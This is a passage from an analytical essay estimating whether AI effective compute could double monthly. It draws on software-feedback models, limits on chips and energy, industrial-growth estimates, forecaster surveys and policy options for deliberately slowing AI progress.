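Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation repeatedly with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They report how many years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, software alone would produce in a shorter time. A year of progress at that pace is roughly a tenfold rise in effective compute, or 3.3 doublings, so we can convert each result into an average doubling time.

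| Result | Probability | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | about 60% | 1.2 months or less |
| At least 3 years of progress in four months | about 40% | 12 days or less |
| At least 10 years of progress in one year | about 20% | 11 days or less |
| At least 10 years of progress in four months | about 10% | 4 days or less |

A full year of monthly doubling is equal to 3.6 years of progress, so its probability is somewhat lower than the 60% in the first row, perhaps about half. (In one place Davidson and Houlden count four doublings a year instead of 3.3, which would make the first row exactly monthly.)

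These probabilities describe what happens after full automation, assuming nobody slows the work down and each doubling of effective compute keeps raising ability as much as it has in the past. They also depend on an r that is probably too high. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Allowing for retraining time barely changed their results.

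### How long the fast period lasts

Running the published equations with every input at its median shows whether the pace is steady, which an average over a year doesn't. The simulation measures software by the amount of research labour it is worth, and counts one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of labour. The figures below are for training efficiency, which is the same as effective compute when chips are fixed. Before automation, training efficiency doubles every six months.

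| Initial speed-up | First doubling | Shortest doubling | Time spent doubling monthly or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.5 months | 1.3 months | None |
| 6x | 1 month | 26 days | 7 months |
| 8x | 23 days | 20 days | 7 months |
| 16x | 11 days | 10 days | 5 months |
| 32x | 6 days | 5 days | 4 months |

The fast period never lasts much more than seven months. A larger initial speed-up makes progress faster but also uses up the room for improvement sooner, so r falls sooner. With the median speed-up of 8x, training efficiency has risen about 700-fold when its doubling time returns to a month. Software is then less than halfway to its limit in the simulation, but r has dropped to about 0.7.

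The 6x row comes closest to steady monthly doubling. Training efficiency doubles about once a month from the start, and its doubling time stays under five and a half weeks for nine months. The gradual fall in r can therefore keep the pace near one doubling a month for most of a year, if the initial speed-up is the right size.

Other assumptions about the limits don't lengthen the fast period much. With the median speed-up, moving the limits from 11 to 16 orders of magnitude away extends it from seven months to about nine. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that r might instead stay near its starting value until software is almost at the limit. Progress would then keep accelerating and reach the limit after about nine months. But if r starts at 0.8, the doubling time rises above a month after two months.

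These runs all leave out growth in the chip supply, which would prolong the fast period, and any discovery that changes how AI works so much that past trends no longer apply. Davidson and Houlden think such a discovery is the likelier way to get 30 years of progress in one year, because the alternative is 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

### How far away the limits of software are

No program could make a pocket calculator think like an expert, so there must be a limit to what better software can achieve on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away that limit is in two parts, first from current software to the human brain and then from the brain to the limit.

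They assume that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, and that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28. Training would then be 10,000 times less efficient than human learning, a gap of four orders of magnitude. They widen this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude because both numbers are very uncertain.

The second part is how far human learning falls short of the best possible. Under the Chinchilla rule, a language model should train on about 20 fragments of text for each of its parameters. A brain has around 10^14 synapses, which Davidson and Houlden treat as parameters, but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, assuming one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain that learned for much longer could reach the same ability with 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Evolution couldn't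 have produced such a brain, because animals don't live for thousands of years. Most of what people learn is also irrelevant to their jobs. An AI researcher trained only on relevant material might gain another factor of three to ten, and better material and learning methods could add more.

The evidence for all of this is thin. A rule fitted to language models may not apply to brains, and Davidson and Houlden say this part of the estimate took a fair amount of guesswork. Their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would allow monthly doubling to last between 20 months and four and a half years.

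Newer information suggests that the first gap may be smaller than they assumed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If a model of that size could automate AI research, its training would be only about 100 times less efficient than human learning. The total room for improvement would then shrink by a factor of 100, or almost seven months of monthly doubling, because efficiency gains that companies make before full automation can't be made again afterwards.

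### What chips could add

Once software progress slows, effective compute can keep growing only if companies have better chips or more of them. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a feedback loop for each. In the first, AI takes over the research at chip designers, chip makers and their equipment suppliers. In the second, AI and robots build and run the chip factories and do the mining and transport needed to supply them.

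| Source of growth | Main delay | Room left (orders of magnitude) | Time at monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 12 | 40 months |
| Better chips | Adapting factories and printing new chips: many months | 6 | 20 months |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | Building factories: years | 5 | 17 months |
| More chips, with all of the sun's energy | Not estimated | 9 more | 30 months |

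Gaining the six orders of magnitude from better chips would require engineers to approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that an ordinary computation can use. Today's type of chip can probably improve by only about two of those six. Altogether, there is room on Earth for 23 orders of magnitude of growth, or 6.4 years of monthly doubling. Using the sun's whole output would raise the total to 32, or nearly nine years.

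Those totals assume that all the room is used at the required pace, which the delays make hard. Suppose a chip factory takes two years to build. For production to double every month, each round of construction would have to multiply capacity by 2^24, or about 17 million. That is more than seven orders of magnitude, but production on Earth has room to grow by only five. Monthly doubling through production alone is therefore impossible unless factories can be built much faster.

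Effective compute would double every month if software, chip quality and chip numbers each doubled every three months, because the three multiply together. At that pace, chip numbers would reach their limit on Earth first, after a little over four years. Current growth is much slower. The combined computing power of newly sold chips, which reflects both quality and quantity, doubles every nine months, a ninth of the rate needed for monthly doubling.

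Physics may allow growth much faster than monthly doubling. Forethought considers it conceivable that effective compute could eventually double in about a day, around 100 times as fast as now. For software, it argues that developers can add and test some improvements to an existing model within a day. For production, it notes that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double within days. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, though, and chips that can might take longer to make. Forethought presents the figure as a theoretical maximum rather than a forecast, so it mainly gives a reason not to treat one month as a natural barrier.

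### Could factories and power plants double in months?

World economic growth has sped up before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into eras with roughly constant doubling times. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the era of hunting and gathering. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, about 250 times as fast, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, about 60 times as fast as farming communities did.

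Hanson suggests that machines able to do most human mental work could bring a similar jump, because human labour is the scarce input in almost every industry. He estimates the new doubling time at a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 instead gives a range of about three weeks to three months, but both ranges include a month.

By Hanson's count, the economy doubled nine times in the first era, seven times in the second and ten times so far in the third. If a new era of monthly doubling lasted for a similar number of doublings, it would end within a year. But two past transitions are very little evidence, and this pattern doesn't explain how anyone would build factories that quickly.

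*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and all output went into building more capacity. It uses government tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, along with data on each industry's equipment. With the production methods of 2017, physical output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half the output went to consumers.

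Reaching that pace would take time, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few of the machine tools that robots and factories require. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again.

Monthly doubling would require very different production methods. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder looks at energy, the tightest constraint in the tables. A power system's growth is limited by how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. If this takes T days, the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T days. Solar power now takes about a year. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades, which is wasteful in an economy that will soon replace most of its equipment anyway. Binder sketches a system of very thin panels, batteries and power lines designed to last one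 year, which would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days.

That would allow a doubling every week. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to about 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Even with up to 12 days of delay at every link in the supply chain, the various designs could double in 10 days to a month.

Energy alone therefore needn't prevent monthly doubling, but the design relies on abundant robot labour and on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Other industries would also have to keep up. In the tables, an automated economy running its factories at full capacity doubles in about seven months. Making energy free only shortens that to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck. Binder expects mining and smelting to be manageable, but is less sure about robots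 and chips, which have long and complicated supply chains.

Chips are the most important of these for AI. In the discussion of *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, a reader argued that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of all physical capital, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. The reader answered that this would work only if money can speed up a very complex industry. Binder may well be right about the growth of the whole economy, which can double without doubling its most advanced chips, but AI's computing power mostly can't double without doubling them.

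Construction times are another reason for doubt. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as close to the best current practice for large plants. Robot crews working around the clock might build such plants in three to six months. With monthly doubling, demand would grow 8-fold to 64-fold in that time, so each new group of factories would need far more capacity than all the existing ones combined.

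Solar panels that supplied the world's current energy use of 18 terawatts and then doubled every month would cover all the land on Earth in less than nine months. Computing could grow for longer because it starts from a small share of the world's energy use. Data centres use roughly 0.06 terawatts on average, and covering all land with panels would provide about 100,000 times as much. This matches Forethought's figure of five orders of magnitude for chip production.

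Current growth is far below these rates. The International Energy Agency projects that the world's data centres will roughly double their electricity use by 2030, which is one doubling in several years. Slow grid connections hold back new data centres, and so do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished part. More intelligent software could help companies plan around some of these shortages, but it can't substitute for missing hardware such as electrical transformers.

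### When several loops run together

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself may keep going with help from others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating if all these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

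This matters for software with an r below 1. Suppose r is 0.8, and each doubling of software doubles research effort by doubling the AI workforce. Each doubling then leads to only 0.8 of a further doubling, so progress slows. If each doubling also earns enough money, and helps enough with chip design, to raise research effort by another 0.3 of a doubling, it leads to 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04, further doublings, and progress accelerates slightly.

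In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation of the remaining tasks advances quickly enough. As with the earlier models, infinite growth in the simulation doesn't imply that the economy would spend long at any particular doubling time.

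The economic loop is the most disputed of the three. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress, but its forecasts of economic growth are orders of magnitude below those of people who expect explosive growth. If it is right, revenue would pay for much less of the next round of chips and research.

Leaving aside human bottlenecks such as regulation, Forethought puts the chance that the software loop alone accelerates at about 50%, rising to 75% when chip technology is included and 90% when robots also build the factories. But the additional loops are slow. A new chip factory takes years to produce any chips, while the fast period in the software simulation ends within about nine months.

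Monthly doubling might happen in two separate periods. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, enough for ten months of monthly doubling, and then slows. Improvements in chip design and production then drive progress, slowly at first and eventually extremely fast. The pause between the two periods would last until AI and robots had cut the time it takes to build a chip factory from years to months.

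## How likely do forecasters think it is, and could people choose to slow it?

The forecasting question closest to monthly doubling comes from a small pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The respondents were 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would mean tripling the pace. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

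How close a tripling comes to monthly doubling depends on how fast effective compute grew in the baseline years:

| Baseline growth in a year | Doublings in six years | Doubling time if they fit into two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 19.9 | 1.2 months |
| 15x | 23.4 | 1 month |
| 50x | 33.9 | 0.7 months |

At the baseline of 15x a year used earlier, the question is almost exactly whether effective compute will double every month for two years. The true baseline may be higher, because METR also wanted to count gains from the later stages of training.

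The two years also have to end before 2029, so they must begin by the start of 2027. If the pace in 2027 is twice the baseline, which is METR's recent estimate for Anthropic, the pace in 2028 would have to be four times the baseline, or a doubling about every 24 days. Monthly doubling that started in mid-2028 would probably come too late to count. The survey's probabilities therefore understate the chance that monthly doubling will happen at all, even briefly.

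The forecasters also answered the question assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. METR concludes that most of the disagreement was about whether AI will become that good. The experts thought a tripling more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were still much more sceptical. Both groups doubted that physical computing power would start growing much faster, and thought acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after pretraining.

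These numbers are only suggestive because they come from 18 participants, some of whom seem to have understood the question differently. They also date from August 2025, before most of the evidence appeared that AI was speeding up its own development. Davidson and Houlden's figure of about 60% for three years of progress in one year is much higher, partly because it assumes that full automation has already happened.

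### When AI could take over the research

Most individual forecasts are about the automation of AI research and don't estimate how fast progress would be. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gives a 60% or higher chance that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic but relies mainly on public evidence. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also reports a 30% chance by 2027.

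Much of Clark's evidence concerns engineering. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of research papers from their code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench, which is harder, tests how well agents can improve small open models through further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25% to 28%, while versions trained by companies' own researchers scored 51%.

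Clark doesn't think AI can yet come up with radically new ideas, but argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from making a working system bigger, finding what breaks and fixing it. Clark expects an AI that could do only this to still move the field forward, though more slowly than one with original insights. The forecast could therefore come true without any speed-up, for example if the successor took as long to build as its predecessor. Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but didn't give a rate in that remark.

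The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects automation sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%.

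The main reason for the change was METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues interpret it to mean that AI has sped up progress there to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, the chance of such a large speedup by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

They checked the new date with several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about what to try) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate gives a median of February 2027.

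Several of the methods rely on the same recent evidence from Anthropic, so this agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers is a better guide, most of the dates should be later. The group also published within a week of METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

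### Turning dates into speeds

A simpler model from the AI Futures Project can be adapted to give a date for monthly doubling. The group built it in August to forecast when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning the coding uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current uplift is 2x, the gain doubles every five months, and the milestone requires an uplift of 20x. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in about May 2028.

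By the earlier estimates, effective compute would double every month if researchers became 13 to 27 times as productive. If uplift across all of research followed the same path as coding uplift, it would reach 13x after 18 months, in February 2028, and 27x after about 23 and a half months, in July 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift is doubling faster, about every three and a half months after the group adjusts for Claude Mythos Preview being above the long-term trend. At that rate, monthly doubling would begin around the end of 2027.

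These dates are probably too early. AI helps more with coding than with the rest of research, and starting from an uplift of 1.5x instead of 2x adds five months. More importantly, tasks that are hard to automate could cap the uplift before it reaches 13x, and the calculation includes no such cap.

The time needed to train AI models also slows progress. When the AI Futures Project added training runs to its full forecasting model in August, very fast acceleration became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. In a quarter of the simulations, Halstead set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work.

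The main argument for an earlier date is that progress could compound. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But by the best estimates, the feedback loop is much too weak to sustain itself.

### How forecasts have gone wrong

A careful forecast can fail quickly, as one of Cotra's did. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours in case the trend had become steeper, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

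A few weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, but the model solved 14 of 19 software tasks thought to take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

Cotra may have overcorrected. GPT-6 Astra's horizon in September was about 40 hours, already at the 80th percentile of Cotra's original forecast. If the best horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be just under 80 hours at the end of December. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks have changed since January, but the first forecast looks about three times too low and the second somewhat too high. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026. With less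 than a month left, people still direct most of the research at the leading companies.

Other forecasters have underestimated AI at coding too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an earlier expectation that time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long.

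But *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 could also be an overestimate. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains why that forecast is unlikely to be right.

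Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI does on checkable software tasks, while detailed schedules for AI's wider progress have tended to be too fast. Monthly doubling of effective compute depends on both coding ability and wider progress, because better coding has to speed up research, and that research has to produce better models.

Forecasters also revise their dates sharply when new evidence arrives. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain, had a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Because medians shift this much, a forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong by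 a year or more.

### Which sceptical arguments has 2026 tested?

Evidence from 2026 has undermined one common reason for doubt, that AI tools don't make skilled programmers faster. METR's early-2025 trial had supported that claim, but by February METR (2026) reported that newer models speed developers up materially. The speed-up in the raw data was small, between about 1.04x and 1.2x according to the AI Futures Project. METR thinks the true effect was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or left some of their work out of the study. These omissions also make the trial method unreliable now.

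The evidence on research judgement is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste. Those tasks had checkable answers, however, and when the goal was more open, METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that AI designed. Clark also notes, in the sceptics' favour, that in the ten years since AlphaGo's "move 37", a famously creative move in a 2016 Go match, no comparable insight from AI has replaced it as the standard example.

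Economists who expect bottlenecks have a stronger case, but most of it remains untested. Whitfill and colleagues predict long delays if companies' computing power grows more slowly, but the slowdown in their projection begins around 2028. Cunningham and colleagues add that electricity, capital or the growth of the wider economy could limit computing power. They also distinguish being able to automate research from actually doing it. Companies might keep people in the process for years because of regulation or slow organisational change.

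Their estimate that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself also still stands after METR's October finding, because it already assumed the uplift of about 4x that the finding implies. But they expect the feedback to get stronger, so this could soon change.

On balance, evidence from 2026 has made it harder to doubt that AI will soon automate much of AI research. It is much weaker evidence against the view that automation will bring only a moderate speed-up. Someone could accept the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher and still reasonably doubt that monthly doubling would follow.

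### Slowing progress on purpose

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. The chance of something happening by a given date is lower if companies or governments might slow progress. For example, if monthly doubling had a 50% chance without restraint, and there was a 30% chance of restraint strong enough to prevent it, the overall chance would be 35%.

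Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning level that the company reaches when AI progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this level. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that it already has.

At twice the old pace, effective compute would double roughly every month and a half, so this warning would come before monthly doubling, but possibly not long before. With the central exponents that Chan and colleagues use for a fully automated company, the doubling time would then fall to one month in a little over two months.

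Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare. Their options include requiring safety measures before development can continue, limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and arranging with data centre operators to pause particular AI research workloads. A limit per period would act directly on the doubling time, but it would need frequent checks, because at one doubling a month effective compute grows eightfold between quarterly reviews.

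Restricting computing power would work less directly. By the Redwood Research rule used earlier, halving a company's experimental compute slows its research by only about 27%. Halving the speed of research would require cutting experimental compute to about a fifth.

Any limit on capabilities also needs a measure that companies can't easily get around. OpenAI's November proposal uses perplexity, and Anthropic replied that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A cap based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3. It could still slow the recent rapid gains from pretraining, so it might work as one of several limits.

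Competition is the biggest obstacle to all these measures. Automating research would give a company a major advantage over its rivals, and Clark notes that start-ups are pursuing this too, including one that had just raised $500 million. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to act first. A company that slows down alone may therefore affect who leads more than how fast the field advances.

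Competition also makes the pace harder to check. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An inspector enforcing a limit may need the same evidence that would help a competitor catch up. Chan and colleagues want research on ways to verify agreements, along with mandatory reporting to governments and independent auditors, who could see such evidence without publishing it.

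Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, followed by an international agreement. Their group had already described such an agreement in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group is recommending this course, not predicting it, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

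Slowing AI progress also has drawbacks. Chan and colleagues mention that it would delay medical cures and other benefits, and that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favours.
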